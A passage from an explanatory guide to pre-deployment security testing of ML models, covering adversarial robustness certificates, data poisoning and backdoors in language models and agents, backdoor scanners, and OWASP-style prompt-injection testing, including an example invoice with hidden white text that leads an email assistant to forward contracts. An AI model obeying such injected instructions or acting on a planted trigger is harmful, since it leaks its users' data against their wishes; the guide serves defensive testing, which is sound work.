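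In early 2025, the agent that did best on real code broke 21% of the defences. Another agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences, and giving agents the published attack on a defence did not help much. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents combined broke 37%. These 2025 figures probably understate what current agents can do. In 2026, for example, *Claudini* reported that agents had invented attacks on language models that beat the existing methods.

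An owner can already have an agent attack the candidate model first, at low cost. If the attack succeeds, the candidate fails without expert review. If it doesn't, the result is only weak evidence of robustness, as with a failed PGD run, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A robustness certificate gives a lower bound on the model's robustness. It is a proof that no change within *S* alters the model's output for a particular input, whatever method the attacker uses.

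Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, works with almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer. If an attacker moves the original input by a distance *d*, the noisy copies mostly fall where they would have fallen anyway, so the vote can change only gradually. The probability cannot drop below

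Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer is safe as long as this stays above one half, which gives the certified radius

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.64. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, so *p* falls.

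The system has to estimate *p* from a finite number of votes. If 900 of 1,000 copies receive the top answer, the 95% lower limit for *p* is about 88.3%, and the radius shrinks to just under 0.6. The certificate then holds with 95% confidence. Practitioners generally use far more copies and a stricter confidence level, so each prediction takes a lot of computation.

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3/255 in every colour value at once, or a much larger change in a few of them. It does not cover the 8/255 attack, which can move an image by 1.74. The certificate also applies only to the voting system, so if the company deploys the plain filter instead of the smoothed one to save money, the deployed filter is not certified. A certified answer is stable within the radius but can still be wrong.

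### Certificates from formal verification

Formal verification proves a property of the network itself by calculating which outputs are possible for a whole region of inputs. For example, a network might have one input, *x* = 0.5, which an attacker may move by up to 0.1. Two neurons compute *a* = 2*x* − 0.5 and *b* = *x*, and the correct class wins if the margin *a* − *b* + 0.25 is positive. For *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, *a* lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6. Combining the lowest *a* with the highest *b* gives a margin of −0.05, so the proof fails. But *a* and *b* rise together, so they can never take those two values at once. If the verifier splits the range at 0.5 and repeats the calculation on each half, the lowest margins are 0.05 and 0.15, which are both positive, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

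This splitting is called branch and bound. Real networks have thousands of neurons, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly, so the best tools use tighter bounds to avoid splitting where they can. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track within the time limits. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The second-place tool, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

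Most of the competition's cases use networks that are small by current standards, and none is close to the size of a modern language model. The largest network has 138 million parameters and is used in only 18 cases, and the vision transformers had to be cut down to two or three layers.

Networks that are easy to verify are also less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for certification that gets 57.19% of ordinary images right. A verifier could certify 35.49% of all test images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, which is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy. The leading model on RobustBench, a different network, keeps 73.71% accuracy at the same limit, but this is an upper bound because it was tested only against known attacks. RobustBench lists one small network with both kinds of result. Its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack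 is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. When the two figures are that close, the model's owner has as good an answer as testing can give. The tradeoff is that this network gets only 44.73% of ordinary images right.

Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one, but eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool had 955, the winner had one and vibecheck had none. The organisers normally catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so they also include problems whose answers they know in advance. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding may also cause a proof about exact arithmetic to fail on production software for inputs very near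 a boundary. Wu and Xu measured inconsistencies in software of this kind.

Verification may be most useful to the hospital for proving that the risk score moves in the right direction when a patient's measurements change, rather than for defending against attackers. Several competition problems require a proof that an output never moves the wrong way when an input rises, including one about the remaining life of aircraft parts. If the hospital model were a small neural network, a verifier might prove that the risk score never falls as blood oxygen drops, over a whole range of patients. Metamorphic testing can check that relation only one patient at a time.

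### How quickly a certificate runs out

A certificate covers only the stated changes. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) show in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that this coverage can end abruptly. To verify a classifier of handwritten digits against shear, the slanting of an image to one side, they trained a second network to produce slanted versions of a digit and verified the two networks together. A setting, δ, limits how far the slant may depart from a typical one.

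For shear, they certified 76 of 100 correctly classified digits with δ at 0.1, 4 with δ at 0.2, and none with δ at 0.5. For brightness, they certified 99 at the smallest setting and 89 at the largest. A certificate should come with results for several limits, because an owner who read only "76% certified against shear" would not know that the figure falls to 4% when the limit doubles.

The other 96 digits were not necessarily vulnerable, because the verifier had 20 minutes for each and any digit it could not settle in that time counts as uncertified. Doubling δ does not double the angle of the slant, since δ is measured on the second network's own scale. The guarantee also depends on how accurately that network imitates real slanting. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, that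 avoids this imitation by working directly from the geometry of rotation, scaling, shear and translation.

Wu and colleagues also compared training methods. Two of their classifiers had similar average accuracy on randomly slanted digits, at 78.7% and 79.5%, but their worst-case results differed. At δ = 0.1, the verifier certified 37.0% of digits for the first and 73.8% for the second, though part of that difference may be because the second network was easier to verify. A gate based only on average accuracy would have given no reason to prefer either classifier.

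### Whether real attackers behave like this

Nearly all of this research can be criticized for assuming that attackers limit themselves to changes nobody can see and that they calculate gradients. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, challenged the first assumption in 2018. Papers often warned that subtle stickers on a stop sign could confuse a self-driving car, but someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, whose title begins *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, challenged the second. It examined phishing pages that had slipped past a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped company logos.

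I think the complaint about small changes is largely correct and should change what owners test. A phishing filter certified at 8/255 has no guarantee against a cropped logo, because cropping changes many colour values by far more than 8. The owner should build *S* from the changes attackers make, such as cropping, blurring, recolouring, misspelling, paraphrasing and moving the text into an image. One competition problem that Ladner and colleagues describe approximates such a set for text by generating many rewordings of a sentence, converting each into a list of numbers and verifying the smallest box that contains them all. The box includes points that match no sentence and can miss a rewording that nobody generated, but it is still closer to the real problem than a limit on colour values.

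The complaint about gradients is weaker. Testers use gradients because they find failures quickly, and an attacker can find the same failures by trial and error. *Input threats*, a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, estimates that an attacker with no knowledge of the model needs thousands of queries, and that one with full knowledge typically needs about a tenth as many. For a conspicuous patch stuck onto an image, tens of queries may be enough. An attacker who prepares the input on a similar model needs no queries to the target at all. Limits on use therefore help only against an attacker who needs many queries, and at one query a minute, 10,000 queries take about a week. The skill barrier is also falling. If few criminals calculated gradients in 2022 because it took expertise, that may change now that agents can write the attack for them.

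It is hard to think of a plausible attacker for the hospital model, because somebody who can falsify blood results in the hospital's records can do worse things than mislead a risk score. Gaming by staff is more likely. If high scores bring a ward extra staff, nurses may start rounding borderline readings in the direction that raises the score. The hospital can test for this using the same worst-case search with a realistic *S*. It can shift every hand-recorded reading by its normal recording error, always in the direction that raises the score, and count the additional alarms. If a few rounded pulse rates can double the alarms on a ward, the hospital should know before promotion.

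### Copying a model through its queries

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can sometimes reconstruct it by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a copy on the pairs. OWASP's *AI security testing* lists this among the main threats to predictive models, because the copy is valuable and because the attacker can use it to prepare adversarial examples in private. The number of queries needed depends on the model and on how much each answer reveals. A simple logistic regression with 50 inputs has 51 unknown numbers, and an attacker can solve for all of them with 51 well-chosen queries if the model returns exact probabilities, but needs many more if it returns only yes or no. To test for copying, the owner sets a limit equal to the number of queries one account could send before somebody noticed, trains a copy within that limit, and measures how often the copy agrees with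 the original on fresh inputs and how many attacks built on the copy also fool the original. The second measurement matters more for a security gate, since a copy that agrees only 80% of the time may still be good enough to attack with. Rounding the scores and limiting queries per account both make copying harder, though an attacker with many accounts can spread the queries among them.

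## Checks for poisoned data and tampered models

Adversarial examples and model copying target a model that is already trained. Poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the finished model misbehaves. Crude poisoning, such as swapping many labels, lowers overall accuracy, so a test on clean held-out data can reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Unlike adversarial examples, which exploit accidental weaknesses that anyone may discover, a backdoor is a weakness that the attacker creates and already knows how to trigger.

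For the email assistant, this attacker could be a stranger whose web pages ended up in the supplier's training data, an employee of the supplier, or someone who uploaded a modified copy of the model to a public site. Suppose a trigger phrase in an incoming email makes the assistant forward recent attachments. The email need not contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for them would find nothing.

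### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three particular tokens in a row. The chance that three random tokens match it is one in 100,000³, or 10¹⁵. A million random test prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain about a billion positions where the trigger could start, so the chance that it appears anywhere in the test is about one in a million.

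Some attackers choose ordinary words as triggers so that victims set off the backdoor themselves. On 5,000 general queries to three backdoored models, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) found that one-word triggers fired by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of queries and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. At a rate of 0.2%, a test of 300 queries would miss the backdoor 55% of the time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

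Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, and the company secretly sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

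Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which outputs +1 or −1. The attacker instead produces a classifier *g* and a secret key, which lets the attacker turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ for which *g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in feasible (polynomial) time can distinguish *g* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing.

One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a routine that reads part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and changes the classifier's answer when the signature is valid. They prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), a tester without the secret key cannot find even one input on which the altered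 and original classifiers differ. An inspector who reads the classifier's code might still recognise the signature routine.

Another construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and fixed. Each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the first weights so that adding a secret pattern to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This shift reverses the sign of each unit's output and therefore the decision. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

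Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this stronger result for large networks whose weights all change during training. They also describe a partial defence that adds random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing. This stops a backdoor only if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change.

An attacker who can only poison labelled examples has less power. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure that teaches a model to recognise triggers is itself a way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and recover the rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant by poisoning. But a tester at a promotion gate usually has no examples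 of the trigger, and the result does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

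Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger word, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. If perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger, the text was noticeably degraded.

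One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in models of any size. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training tokens would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

The planted behaviour was harmless, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The team also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. In a separate experiment with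 a backdoor that switched the model's language, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset and trained models of three sizes on it. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's address when a trigger appeared. Many of the poisoned documents looked like routine technical notes and stated that the trigger called for that command.

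When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. With a string of rare characters as the trigger, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks. Before the clean training, poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one, so a capability test would not have revealed the poisoning.

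This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the dataset contained about 500,000 of them. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run. The 250-document figure should therefore not be quoted as the number needed for a reliable harmful backdoor. However, the rise in success rate with model size suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable.

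### Backdoors that appear after a check

An owner who checks each supplier's dataset separately could miss poisoned data whose effect grows when it is mixed with clean data, so another check is needed after the datasets are combined. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with the same unusual instruction. The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about as often as before the fine-tuning. When they added clean examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate under that instruction rose to 16%. The clean examples apparently taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction.

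Later training can also strengthen a dormant backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), poisoned fine-tuning taught models to call an attacker-controlled tool, but they called it in at most 0.2% of cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those used in training. The tool gave correct answers, so calling it earned rewards. Language models used as auditors were bad at finding the problem, and only 4.5% of their alarms were correct.

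An agent's memory can change its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, fine-tuned a model to put hidden markers in its normal answers. The agent saved these markers in its memory, and retrieving them later triggered harmful behaviour. The rate of harmful behaviour rose from below 5% to around 90%, with no further action by the attacker. If the email assistant keeps a memory, its owner should test it both with an empty memory and after weeks of simulated use.

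### Checking data and files

Owners can check where each dataset came from, who could change it and whether it has changed since. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can take over an expired address and put a different picture there. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), this kind of attack could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, for about $60.

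A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can reveal such changes because nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. The hospital can record a hash of each data snapshot and compute it again just before training. If the two hashes differ, the data has changed. The data may still be bad even if they match, because someone could have falsified a record before the hospital took the first hash.

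The company can check the supplier's model files the same way. It should get the expected hash from a signed statement rather than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the model there may be able to replace the hash too. The files also need a malware scan. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code, which may run as soon as someone loads a model file, from a backdoor in the weights. A malware scanner can find the code but not the backdoor, because the weights are only numbers.

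### Comparing a model with a trusted version

A small edit to a model's weights can create a backdoor. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a language model. The edited model issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the harmless ones. Comparing hashes with the original would expose this edit, unless the owner had also changed the weights for a legitimate reason, because the hashes would then differ anyway. Public sites contain many altered models. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests.

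An inspector can still look at the pattern of changes, because fine-tuning usually changes many weights, while the edit by Zeng and colleagues changes a few by a lot. Even without the original model, a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of their edited models, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though still a good reason to ask the supplier questions.

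False alarms can also come from a change in training settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that caught every backdoor in its experiments but wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments at each step. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models in a small test but labelled all five clean ones "suspicious", so a gate that required a clean verdict would have blocked every model.

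### Searching for the trigger

Other scanners try to recover the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to find triggers. It gives the model the formatting markers that normally open a conversation, collects the text the model produces, and extracts candidate triggers from it. It then ranks the candidates, partly by whether they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output almost fixed. An approximate trigger often activates the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

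Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, so Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

Some backdoors are hard for scanners to detect. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter generated 512 outputs without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and BAIT, a scanner that looks for suspicious outputs, missed the backdoor.

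The largest of these comparisons, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), used about 800 backdoored models. It tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, in around 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This search found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three gradient-based methods never found it, and instead produced other strings that made the models misbehave. But the researchers had added the planted trigger to the candidates and assumed that the tester knew which behaviour to look for. An owner can try every token in a vocabulary individually, but a three-token trigger has 10¹⁵ possible combinations, which is too many to try.

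### Scanning internal activity

Researchers can also look for unusual activity inside the network when it processes a trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.94 for several detectors on a simple, well-learned trigger. Detectors that relied on internal activity had more trouble with a more complex trigger. These methods need a triggered input to examine, which testers may not have before promotion, so they may be more useful for monitoring live inputs.

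An owner also cannot easily switch off a backdoor as a precaution. Harabor and colleagues tried to do this in 16 models by altering their internal activity, using a direction derived from a few general questions, but this direction worked no better than random ones. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but an owner would not normally know the trigger.

### Records of origin as part of the gate

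No scan can prove that a model has no backdoors, so the checks before promotion have to cover records of the model's origin as well as its behaviour. The hospital can block promotion unless the records show the source of every table, who had permission to change it, matching hashes, the version of the training code and how the software generated its random numbers. The random numbers matter because of the attack that Goldwasser and colleagues described. The company can require the supplier's signature, the name of the base model and a list of later modifications, much as Zeng and colleagues recommend. Some rules require re-running evaluations on a third-party model, which checks its ordinary behaviour but does not replace these records.

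Accurate records do not guarantee clean data, because a supplier may know which web pages it used without knowing that an attacker wrote some of them. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, since a backdoored agent still has to issue the harmful command. For the email assistant, code that blocks messages to unapproved addresses would stop a backdoor from forwarding attachments to a stranger, even if nobody found the trigger.

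## Tests of language-model systems for prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a finished model will read, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. This requires much less access than planting a backdoor, for which the attacker has to reach the training data or the model file. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and outside text such as an email as one sequence of tokens, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are only information.

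### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. An employee who is not allowed to see the salary file might tell the email assistant that a director has approved the file's release, hoping the assistant will fetch it.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read for someone else. Suppose a stranger sends the employee an invoice containing an instruction for any assistant to forward the latest contracts, written in white text on a white background so that the employee doesn't see it. When the employee later asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the invoice and, if the attack works, forwards the contracts in the employee's name. The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier used this method.

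*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which users try to get around the intentions of the model's designer, from prompt injection, in which a third party works against the user. The test that OWASP recommends covers both.

If the assistant can open only what the employee can open, a direct attack cannot reach the salary file, even if the model follows the malicious instructions. An indirect attack lets a stranger use the employee's access, so the company should spend most of its testing time on indirect attacks.

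### Why the model alone is not enough

A model can resist attacks in one system but not in another, so a good test result in one does not show that the model is safe in the other. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in several settings and published the results in February 2026 in a system card, a document describing a developer's tests of a new model. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the model in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards.

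The harm also depends on the system around the model. If the email assistant can only draft replies, an employee might notice a strange draft before sending it, but if the assistant can send messages itself, the same mistake leaks the contracts.

OWASP advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to send their attacks through the system's own interface so that the production filters apply. Testing the bare model could make an email assistant look less safe than it is, because the filters are missing, or safer, because the model has no inbox to read and no way to send anything.

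### The OWASP procedure

The tester begins with a collection of known attacks, from a public repository or a testing tool, and checks that it covers the main strategies. The tester can leave out attacks whose success the company would accept. For example, the company may not mind if an employee gets the assistant to write a rude poem. OWASP suggests keeping these attacks on file, since they may matter much more once the assistant starts answering customers.

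Next, the tester tailors the attacks to the system, because most published attacks don't involve contracts or calendars. The tester lists what an outsider would want from this company, works out which of the assistant's tools could provide it, and writes attacks to match. Some attacks should build up over several messages, because a model that refuses a request in the first message may agree to it by the tenth.

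The attacks then have to enter the system the same way untrusted data does. For the email assistant, that means sending real emails, attachments and calendar invitations to a test mailbox, where the usual software processes them. For systems that search documents before answering, OWASP recommends confirming that the search finds the planted document before testing whether the model follows its instructions. Otherwise, the tester may count an attack that never reached the model as one the system resisted.

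Suppose the tester plants 300 emails. The assistant opens 240, a filter removes 40 of those, and the model reads the other 200. In 10 cases the model tries to send out a contract, and the code that checks addresses blocks all 10. The attack success rate for the whole system is 0 out of 300, but the model follows 5% of the attacks it reads, and only the address check prevents a leak. The company needs both figures, because the second shows what would happen if somebody loosened the address check.

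Each attack also needs a detector to check whether it worked. In one of OWASP's examples, the attack is a request for a person's phone number, and the detector flags any series of digits. This is easy to automate, but it would also flag a date or an order number. Checking the system's actions usually works better than scanning its text. The tester could put an invented contract with a unique reference number in a test mailbox, then flag any outgoing message that contains the number or goes to an unapproved address. The address check works even if the model has encoded or translated the contract. No simple rule can detect a misleading summary, so a person or another language model has to judge it, and either may be wrong.

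Because the model's answers vary between runs, the tester then repeats each attack and reports a rate instead of a single pass or fail. Rewording or reformatting the attacks shows whether a filter detects the attack itself or only its usual wording. OWASP gives limited weight to resistance to such variations, since tools for producing them are widely available and a serious attacker will use them.

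When an attack succeeds, the company has to judge how severe the harm would be. The system fails if the company cannot accept that harm, given how likely an attacker is to get the input into the system. OWASP advises assuming that attackers know all the attacks in the test. For indirect attacks, the likelihood then depends on whether attackers can get their text in front of the model unnoticed. This is easy with an email assistant, since anybody can send an email. A successful attack may be tolerable if it sets off an alarm and staff can respond in time, but an alarm does little good once a contract has been sent outside the company. Severe outcomes count against the system even if they were rare in the test.

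Finally, the company reruns the test at least before every deployment, even if only the standing instructions or the connected tools have changed. It also updates the attacks as new ones appear.

An assistant that refused every request would pass these tests, so OWASP also calls for positive testing, which checks that the system still does its ordinary work. Many harmless emails contain instructions, such as "please forward this to Anna", and the assistant should carry them out when the employee asks it to. Filters need the same check. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary mail. The filter will hold back about 110 ordinary emails for each attack it catches, and employees will soon ask the company to turn it off.

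### Three ways to count successes

Testers report attack success in at least three ways, which can give very different results for the same system. Success per attempt is the share of attempts that worked. Success per scenario is the share of scenarios, such as stealing a contract through an invoice, in which at least one attempt worked. Success after *k* attempts is the chance that an attacker who tries *k* times in a scenario succeeds at least once.

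Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of five scenarios against two assistants. Assistant A fails all ten times in one scenario and never in the others. Assistant B fails twice in every scenario.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Success after 5 attempts, averaged over scenarios | 20% | 78% |
| Success per scenario, with 10 attempts in each | 20% | 100% |

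The first measure is the same for both assistants, although they need different repairs. A has one serious weakness that the company may be able to close off. B has a small weakness in every scenario, so a patient attacker will get through in any of them.

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

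With *p* at 1% and *k* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can make that many attempts by sending one email to each of 100 employees. A low reported rate may therefore still mean that a leak is more likely than not.

If attempts are not independent, the formula can give a figure that is too high or too low. The figure is too high when scenarios differ in difficulty and the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts in one randomly chosen scenario also has only a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who learns between attempts, or tries something different each time, can succeed more often than the formula's figure. If only one of 100 wordings works, a wording picked at random succeeds 1% of the time,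 but an attacker who tries all 100 is certain to succeed.

The formula can be far off, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6. Given a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, it predicts almost 100% after 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports measured rates of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so in some cases all 200 attempts failed. These percentages equal 11/14 and 8/14 when rounded, which suggests that the test had few scenarios. If there were only 14, the 95% confidence interval for the second rate would run from about 29% to 82%.

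Success after *k* attempts is usually the most useful of the three measures for a promotion gate, with *k* set to the number of attempts an attacker could make before somebody noticed. The tester should measure it by making *k* attempts in each scenario, rather than calculating it from the success rate for one attempt.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Repeating a fixed list of attacks, even many times, gives only weak evidence of how well a system resists an attacker who changes tactics. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the original publications had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences.

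One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on its task. Others train the model on examples of known attacks. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences like the first, while an automated search adapted to those defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every scenario in which the fixed attacks had all failed.

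Fixed lists of attacks are misleading because the attacks worked against earlier models, and the developers of later models and defences have had time to prepare for them. A company's own list of 300 attacks will have the same problem after a few rounds of repairs. Like saved adversarial examples, an old list can show whether a repaired fault has returned, but each candidate also needs new attacks written by someone who knows how its defences work.

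Language-model systems should be tested with adaptive attacks for the same reason as image classifiers, but the best attacker may be different. Simple programs find failures in image classifiers much better than people do, whereas Nasr and colleagues found that the automated attacks on language models in 2025 were slow, expensive and often worse than an expert working by trial and error. AI agents have since invented stronger attacks, which may be closing this gap. For now, a company that can afford it should use both automated attacks and human experts.

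The 12 defences may still have some value. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, and did not try to measure how much effort it took. A defence that takes a day of computing to break may be enough for information of little value, but it is not enough for contracts worth millions, and they argue that nobody should call it secure. They also tested each defence with the set-up from its own publication, so their figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

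### Figures in system cards

A company choosing a supplier will find it hard to compare models by the figures in their system cards, even when the cards come from the same developer. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's card of June 2026, in which adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Fable 5 did better on this test, but how safe it is depends on what the percentage counts. If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the attacker succeeds in about one scenario in 240.

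Results also depend on the choice of test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the outside company Gray Swan. On Anthropic's own safety tests for coding and computer use, the same model scored between two earlier ones. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on the previous Sonnet, based partly on a new benchmark. It makes sense to replace a benchmark once developers have learned to pass it, but figures from successive cards may then not be comparable.

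All of these problems affect comparisons between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers used the same attacks, allowed the same number of attempts, gave the models the same tools and treated safeguards in the same way. Otherwise, the lower rate may be due to weaker attacks. An outside benchmark that runs the same test on every company's models avoids some of these problems, though its attacks may work better against one company's models than another's.

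The figures also go out of date within months. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed a newer Anthropic card that again has a section on prompt injection. The company can use the latest cards to shortlist models, but it still has to test its own assistant, because no supplier has tested a model with this company's mailboxes, tools and filters.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

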